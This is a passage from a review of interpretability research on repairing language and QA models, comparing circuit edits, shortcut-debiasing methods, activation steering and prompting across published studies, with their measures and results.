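The highest-ranked features mostly responded to formal or technical language, not to words about race or gender. Shan and Mueller think the model treats such language as a sign of competence and links it to particular groups. Measuring effects revealed features that a developer would have missed by searching the feature labels for "race" or "gender". However, the task is closer to word association than to answering questions about a text.

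### Components that move after further training

Even a well-chosen set of components may not stay valid. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied a related bias, the tendency to continue a sentence more positively when it is about "us" than about "them". They examined connections between components instead of single neurons. To estimate how much a connection matters, they compared its activity on a prompt with its activity on an altered copy, such as one where a meaningless word replaces the group's name, and weighted the difference by its estimated effect on the bias.

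The team replaced the activity on the top 1% of connections with activity from the altered copies, and did the same for an equal number of random connections. The figures are percentage reductions in the bias.

| Model | Top-ranked connections | Random connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.6 | 9.9 |

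Editing the top-ranked connections clearly lowered the bias measure more than editing random ones. But the random edits still produced about a quarter to a half of that reduction, so general disruption can lower a bias measure substantially. Both kinds of edit also made the models worse at judging grammar, completing everyday descriptions and predicting ordinary text. Prama and colleagues therefore present the edit as a way to test the connections and advise against using it as a repair.

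They then trained the models further and located the connections again. After training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its 300 most important connections for "us" prompts. Llama-3-8B kept about half and Llama-2-7B only 2%. So any further training may make a list of components out of date in larger models, and a developer would then have to repeat the search.

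Training meant to reduce the bias had equally mixed effects. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top connections. Llama-3-8B kept none of its top connections for "us" prompts, but 84% of those for "us" and "them" prompts together. If the top connections for one part of a bias can change completely while the combined list changes little, the lists probably depend on the ranking method as well as the model.

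### Instructions as a baseline

Instead of editing a model, one can tell it not to rely on stereotypes, or to choose "unknown" when the text gives no answer. Adiga and colleagues tried a version of this on BBQ. They added a description of a fair-minded persona to the prompt, which improved GPT-J's scores only marginally, and they concluded that prompting is not enough. But GPT-J was not trained to follow instructions, and it could not give the answer a fair-minded person would choose because the "unknown" option had been removed.

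Evidence on models trained to follow instructions is more favourable but inconsistent. Lin and colleagues describe two common approaches, which are telling the model to ignore a person's group and having it answer again after its first response is checked. They object that repeated rewriting makes long conversations slower and more expensive. *I Can Debias* cites earlier findings that asking for an explanation or a second answer can reduce stereotyped responses. In its own tests, however, the effect of prompting depended heavily on the model, and Mistral's performance fell by 15.86% under attempts to provoke biased answers.

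Gamboa and colleagues did not compare their edit with a debiasing prompt, but their German instructions told the models to read the context carefully and not to make up an answer, while the English ones only asked for the correct answer. Before any edit, Llama's score was lower in German (0.21) than in the other three languages (0.34 to 0.62), whereas Olmo's was higher (0.55, compared with 0.38 to 0.41). The German questions covered only gender, so these differences are weak evidence of the instruction's effect. A proper comparison would give one model the same questions with and without that instruction and report accuracy in both kinds of context.

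Anthropic's study compared steering with prompting on political opinions, not on BBQ. The share of anti-abortion answers moved between 12.8% and 83.0% when Claude 3 Sonnet was told that it generally supported abortion rights or generally opposed abortion. Steering with the anti-abortion feature raised that share by 50%. Prompts had side effects too, as 16.3% of answers opposed immigration when the model was told to generally support abortion rights, compared with 51.5% when it was told to generally oppose abortion. Durmus and colleagues found neither method clearly better, but prompting doesn't require access to the model's internals.

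## Whether repairs carry over and whether simpler methods do as well

A repair can make a model rely less on a shortcut without making it better at answering new questions. Researchers commonly judge repairs by accuracy on a different dataset, and treat a rise as a sign that the model has stopped using the shortcut. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured both this accuracy and the model's reliance on shortcuts, and found that accuracy was a poor indicator of reliance.

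### Measuring reliance by splitting the test

Their method compares a model's scores on questions where a shortcut should help and questions where it shouldn't:

1. They write a program that gives each question a number for the suspected shortcut, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest word of the question.
2. They choose a threshold and split the test questions into two groups.
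3. They draw 800 questions at random from each group, count the exactly correct answers, and repeat this 100 times.
4. They measure the gap between the two ranges of scores.

If *E*<sup>low</sup> and *E*<sup>high</sup> are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a group's scores, the model's reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{bias}=\max\big(0,\;E_1^{low}-E_2^{high},\;E_2^{low}-E_1^{high}\big)$$

Suppose a model scores between 80% and 86% when the answer is near a question word, and between 70% and 76% when it is far away. The bias is the gap between these ranges, 80 − 76 = 4 points. If the ranges overlap, the bias is zero, so this is a conservative measure.

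A model can also lower its bias by getting worse at the easier group, so Mikula and colleagues report its score on the harder group as well. One group may be harder for people too. Several people had answered each SQuAD validation question, so the team could measure the gap between the groups for humans. It was considerable only when questions were grouped by answer length.

The team examined seven shortcuts in SQuAD. Five came from earlier studies: answers near a question word, answers early in the passage, short answers, answers worded like the question, and passages that share many words with the question. They added two from their own observations, which concern how many names in the passage fit the question and where the question's subject appears relative to the answer.

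### Less reliance without better accuracy

They then applied three repairs to BERT, addressing six of the shortcuts one at a time. Resampling repeats questions from the rarer group until both groups are equally common in training. LearnedMixin, the method behind LMH, trains the model alongside a second one that relies on the shortcut. Confidence regularization trains the model to copy an ordinary QA model, but with less confidence on questions where the shortcut works.

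The table gives the change in F1 score, averaged over three datasets that the model had not trained on.

| Shortcut targeted | Resampling | LearnedMixin | Confidence regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer near a question word | +0.6 | −1.3 | +2.8 |
| Answer worded like the question | −0.4 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Short answer | −2.7 | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Names that fit the question | +1.0 | −3.6 | +2.3 |
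| Position of the question's subject | −1.5 | −5.8 | +2.2 |
| Words shared with the passage | +0.3 | −8.2 | +1.5 |

Resampling was the only repair that consistently reduced reliance on the targeted shortcut, but it slightly lowered average accuracy. LearnedMixin reduced reliance the most on average and lowered accuracy the most. Confidence regularization raised accuracy in every row, but it increased the model's reliance on the targeted shortcut by 1.1 points when it targeted answers near a question word and by 0.9 points when it targeted shared words.

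In those two cases, the gain can't have come from using the targeted shortcut less. Training a model to copy another model's predictions with reduced confidence may itself improve results. Reducing confidence on randomly chosen questions would test this, but the reported comparisons don't include that control.

Most of the improvement also came from one dataset. Confidence regularization added an average of 5.9 points on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 1.3 on TriviaQA. On AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool QA models, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. If the model had stopped relying on shortcuts, we would expect a clear gain on AdversarialQA.

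Mikula and colleagues suggest that accuracy on a new dataset is misleading because datasets share shortcuts. They trained RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, on each of four datasets and tested every version on SQuAD. Every shortcut that the model learned from SQuAD also appeared when it was trained on at least one other dataset, and training on TriviaQA made all of them stronger. A shortcut may therefore still work on a new dataset, in which case that dataset is not an out-of-distribution test in the sense used here. Only training on AdversarialQA reduced reliance on every shortcut for which the model's gap exceeded the human gap.

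These results come from single training runs. LearnedMixin is also very sensitive to its settings, which the team tuned on the shortcut where it lost least, so some of its losses may be due to poor tuning. A successful repair could also increase reliance on other shortcuts. In the cases where each method worked best, that reliance rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average.

Across pretrained models, lower reliance on shortcuts mostly went together with better accuracy on new datasets. The exception was T5, which had the best accuracy on the new datasets but did not rely less on shortcuts. Switching to a larger version of RoBERTa produced the largest drop in reliance, 1.2 points on average, and requires no knowledge of the shortcut.

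### How many counterexamples are enough

Resampling relies on the assumption that equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful examples will remove a shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues found that the mix a model needs depends on how easily the model learns the shortcut.

When answering from a passage, models began favouring answers in its first sentence within a few hundred training steps. In multiple choice, they at first favoured the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. By the end of training, they relied more on a word in the option that hinted at whether it was correct, such as "and" in the RACE dataset.

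To measure how easy a shortcut is to learn, the team used questions where only that shortcut worked. They trained a model on a small part of the data, had it predict the answers to the next part, added that part to the training data and started again. The total is the description length:

$$L=\sum_n-\log_2 p(y_n\mid x_n)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer *y*<sub>n</sub> to question *x*<sub>n</sub> before training on that question. A model that learns quickly has a low total. For BERT on RACE, the total was 0.52 kilobits with the telltale word and 4.16 kilobits with shared words.

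They then trained BERT on sets of 5,000 questions from SQuAD or 4,000 from RACE, varying the share of counterexamples (questions where the shortcut fails). The model did equally well on both kinds of question when counterexamples made up 70% of the training set for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for shared words. Above those shares, it got worse at questions where the shortcut worked. For two other shortcuts, matching a sentence to the question and picking the only name of the right type, the gap between the two kinds of question persisted at almost every share.

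Shinoda and colleagues conclude that models need fewer counterexamples to avoid the shortcuts they learn most easily, and that rebalancing alone can't remove the others. But a model can score equally well on examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails without having lost the shortcut. With four options, the one sharing the most words is correct 25% of the time by chance, so word overlap is uninformative when counterexamples make up 75% of the data. At 90%, that option is correct only 10% of the time, so a model can learn to avoid it. The scores may have been equal at 90% because this learned avoidance cancelled out a remaining preference for shared words, much as models on VQA-CP could gain by reversing their usual answers.

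The gaps that persisted may also reflect how hard the questions are, since a question that nearly repeats a sentence from its passage is probably easier for people too. Mikula and colleagues found that word overlap made little difference to human performance, but they defined that shortcut differently.

A developer who knows which shortcut a model takes could still use these results to decide how many counterexamples to collect, or whether to try something else. In these experiments, though, fixed rules identified the shortcuts without model explanations.

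### Prompting compared with steering

Repairs inside a model face a tougher comparison, because anyone can write a prompt instead. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on a large scale for steering, which means making a model's output express a chosen concept. It tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The model received an ordinary instruction and had to work the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response.

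A language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (*C*), followed the instruction (*I*) and was fluent (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the instruction. The scores in the table are averages over two layers of each model.

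| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT: train a small change to the internal state | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tune all weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA: train a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and produce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Add the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 |
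| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting was no better than LoReFT on the smaller model but much better on the larger one. The sparse autoencoder features did badly on both models, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to poor labels.

They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average-difference method scored 0.942 and the labelled features 0.695. Choosing features using labelled examples raised their score to 0.917, but simply counting words scored 0.914. The features chosen using examples were slightly worse at steering than the original ones, so finding where a model represents a concept does not show that changing it there will work.

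AxBench is only indirect evidence about QA. A prompt can name a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the models had been trained to follow such instructions. It may be harder to remove a bias with an instruction. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to treat the options fairly, its preference for certain option letters did not shrink.

### Attempts to close the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For instance, a feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. When the labels came from several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

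The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, possibly because they are simpler, and LoRA might have done better with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, but a developer who wants to control a particular concept may find no feature that matches it well. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products.

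Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by examining what a prompt does inside a model. They ran the same response with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of internal states from the other. The prompt changed the state strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Most steering methods add the same amount everywhere, so the team designed one that adjusts the amount at each token:

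$$A'=A+\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(A\cdot w+b)\,z$$

Here *A* is the internal state, *z* is the direction of the change and *α* sets its overall strength. The middle factor, which depends on the state, sets the strength for each token, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The method outperformed earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

Here, measuring the model led to a specific change that many earlier methods had not included. But for some traits, Heyman and Vandeputte found that imitating the prompt accurately worked less well than training directly for the desired response, without requiring the internal states to match. The measurement helped in designing the method, even if it doesn't fully account for the gain.

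*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger comparison that also measured side effects. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using MMLU, BBQ and other benchmarks to check what else changed. No method that steers the internal state expressed the concept better than prompting without doing more damage overall. On the larger model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised measures of side effects. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the damage. When the prompts were in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the responses became less relevant and less fluent.

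Yang and colleagues measure bias on BBQ as distance from zero, so a model doesn't gain by reversing its stereotypes. They use BBQ to check for side effects, and don't steer models to answer it better. Both Gemma models date from 2024, and neither this comparison nor AxBench shows whether prompting or steering removes a shortcut better from a current QA model.

### A stricter test for attention heads

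An internal repair should also keep working when the question changes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that several common kinds of evidence can fail to establish this. He studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

In Qwen2.5-7B, five attention heads seemed to matter for adding and subtracting times. Switching them off lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of prompt. The type of task could be identified from their activity. Restoring the leading head's original activity at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the damage.

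Quirke then copied that activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have made the model more likely to answer with the sum. The log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same operation. The copied activity was therefore carrying general context from the first prompt.

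No head tested this way passed, though the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The test may also miss some effects. Transferring a known task instruction into a prompt that left the task open raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%, but the transfer could not override a prompt that explicitly asked for something else.

Although the experiment doesn't include a QA benchmark, a shortcut or a stereotype, it is relevant to claims that a component "stores" a preference for a letter or a social group, since those claims often rest on switching the component off. A repair can succeed even if the component's activity would have a different meaning in another prompt, as long as switching it off reduces the unwanted behaviour on new questions.

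### Citations and opinions

Evidence from the whole field might help where individual experiments leave the value of explanations uncertain. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined the influence of interpretability and analysis research on natural language processing. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also annotated 556 papers by topic and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability and analysis.

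Papers in the area were well cited, mostly by work outside it. Of the respondents, 133 considered the research important. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without it. They rated it most important for work on reasoning and bias, while 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models.

Citations are weak evidence that research caused anything, because authors cite papers for many reasons. The most influential interpretability papers were most often cited as background. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from outside interpretability and analysis that the search engine Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the area's ten most cited papers. Over a third proposed new methods, which the team presents as evidence that the research leads to better models. But many papers in the field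 propose new methods, so without a comparison group we can't tell whether a third is unusual. Of the 50 most cited papers from outside the area, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability or analysis work.

The area is also defined broadly enough to include any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave. A method for reducing bias can therefore count as influenced by the area because it cites a dataset for measuring stereotypes, even though such a dataset can be valuable without explaining any model.

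The survey is weak for a different reason: nobody has seen what the field would look like without this research. Respondents who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it gave it less credit for progress than others did. They may have judged it more accurately, or the others may have known only its best papers. PhD students made up 41.3% of the respondents, and the survey did not define "progress". One respondent objected that the questions covered whether the research was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time.

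### Actions that would not otherwise have happened

Orgad and colleagues include this missing comparison in their definition of actionable interpretability research. Such research must produce an insight that leads to decisions nobody would have made without it, and those decisions must serve a purpose beyond interpretability itself. The researchers rate this work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support it. For example, a statement that findings "could inform safety research" is vague and untested, whereas a method for editing a model, presented with experimental results, can score well on both criteria.

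For actions that change a model's output, they propose four tests:

- Does the method beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and not only other interpretability methods?
- Does changing the identified components have the predicted effect?
- Does the finding hold for other inputs, models and training runs?
- Does the component explain the behaviour better than alternatives would, and do unrelated abilities survive the change?

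The last test covers much of what a random-explanation control does, and most steering methods failed the first test in AxBench. But the line between interpretability and its alternatives is not always clear. AxBench treats LoReFT, which came second, as a fine-tuning baseline, while Orgad and colleagues cite the same approach as a success inspired by interpretability. Someone might also have invented it without interpretability findings, and a good test score can't show whether that is true.

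They concede that people who mainly want better models need decisive evidence that these methods outperform alternatives with little extra effort, and that "We currently lack this evidence for many research lines". At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

Others reject usefulness as the standard. The researcher David Bau defends work driven by curiosity because, he argues, nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Several of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents also valued the research as science, whatever its effect on performance. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary and don't ask every paper to produce an immediate benefit. They cite a 2021 study that described parts of a language model as a key-value memory. The study recommended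 no particular action, but later researchers used it to develop methods for editing models. This example supports Bau's point, but it was chosen in hindsight, so it can't show how often such work proves useful.
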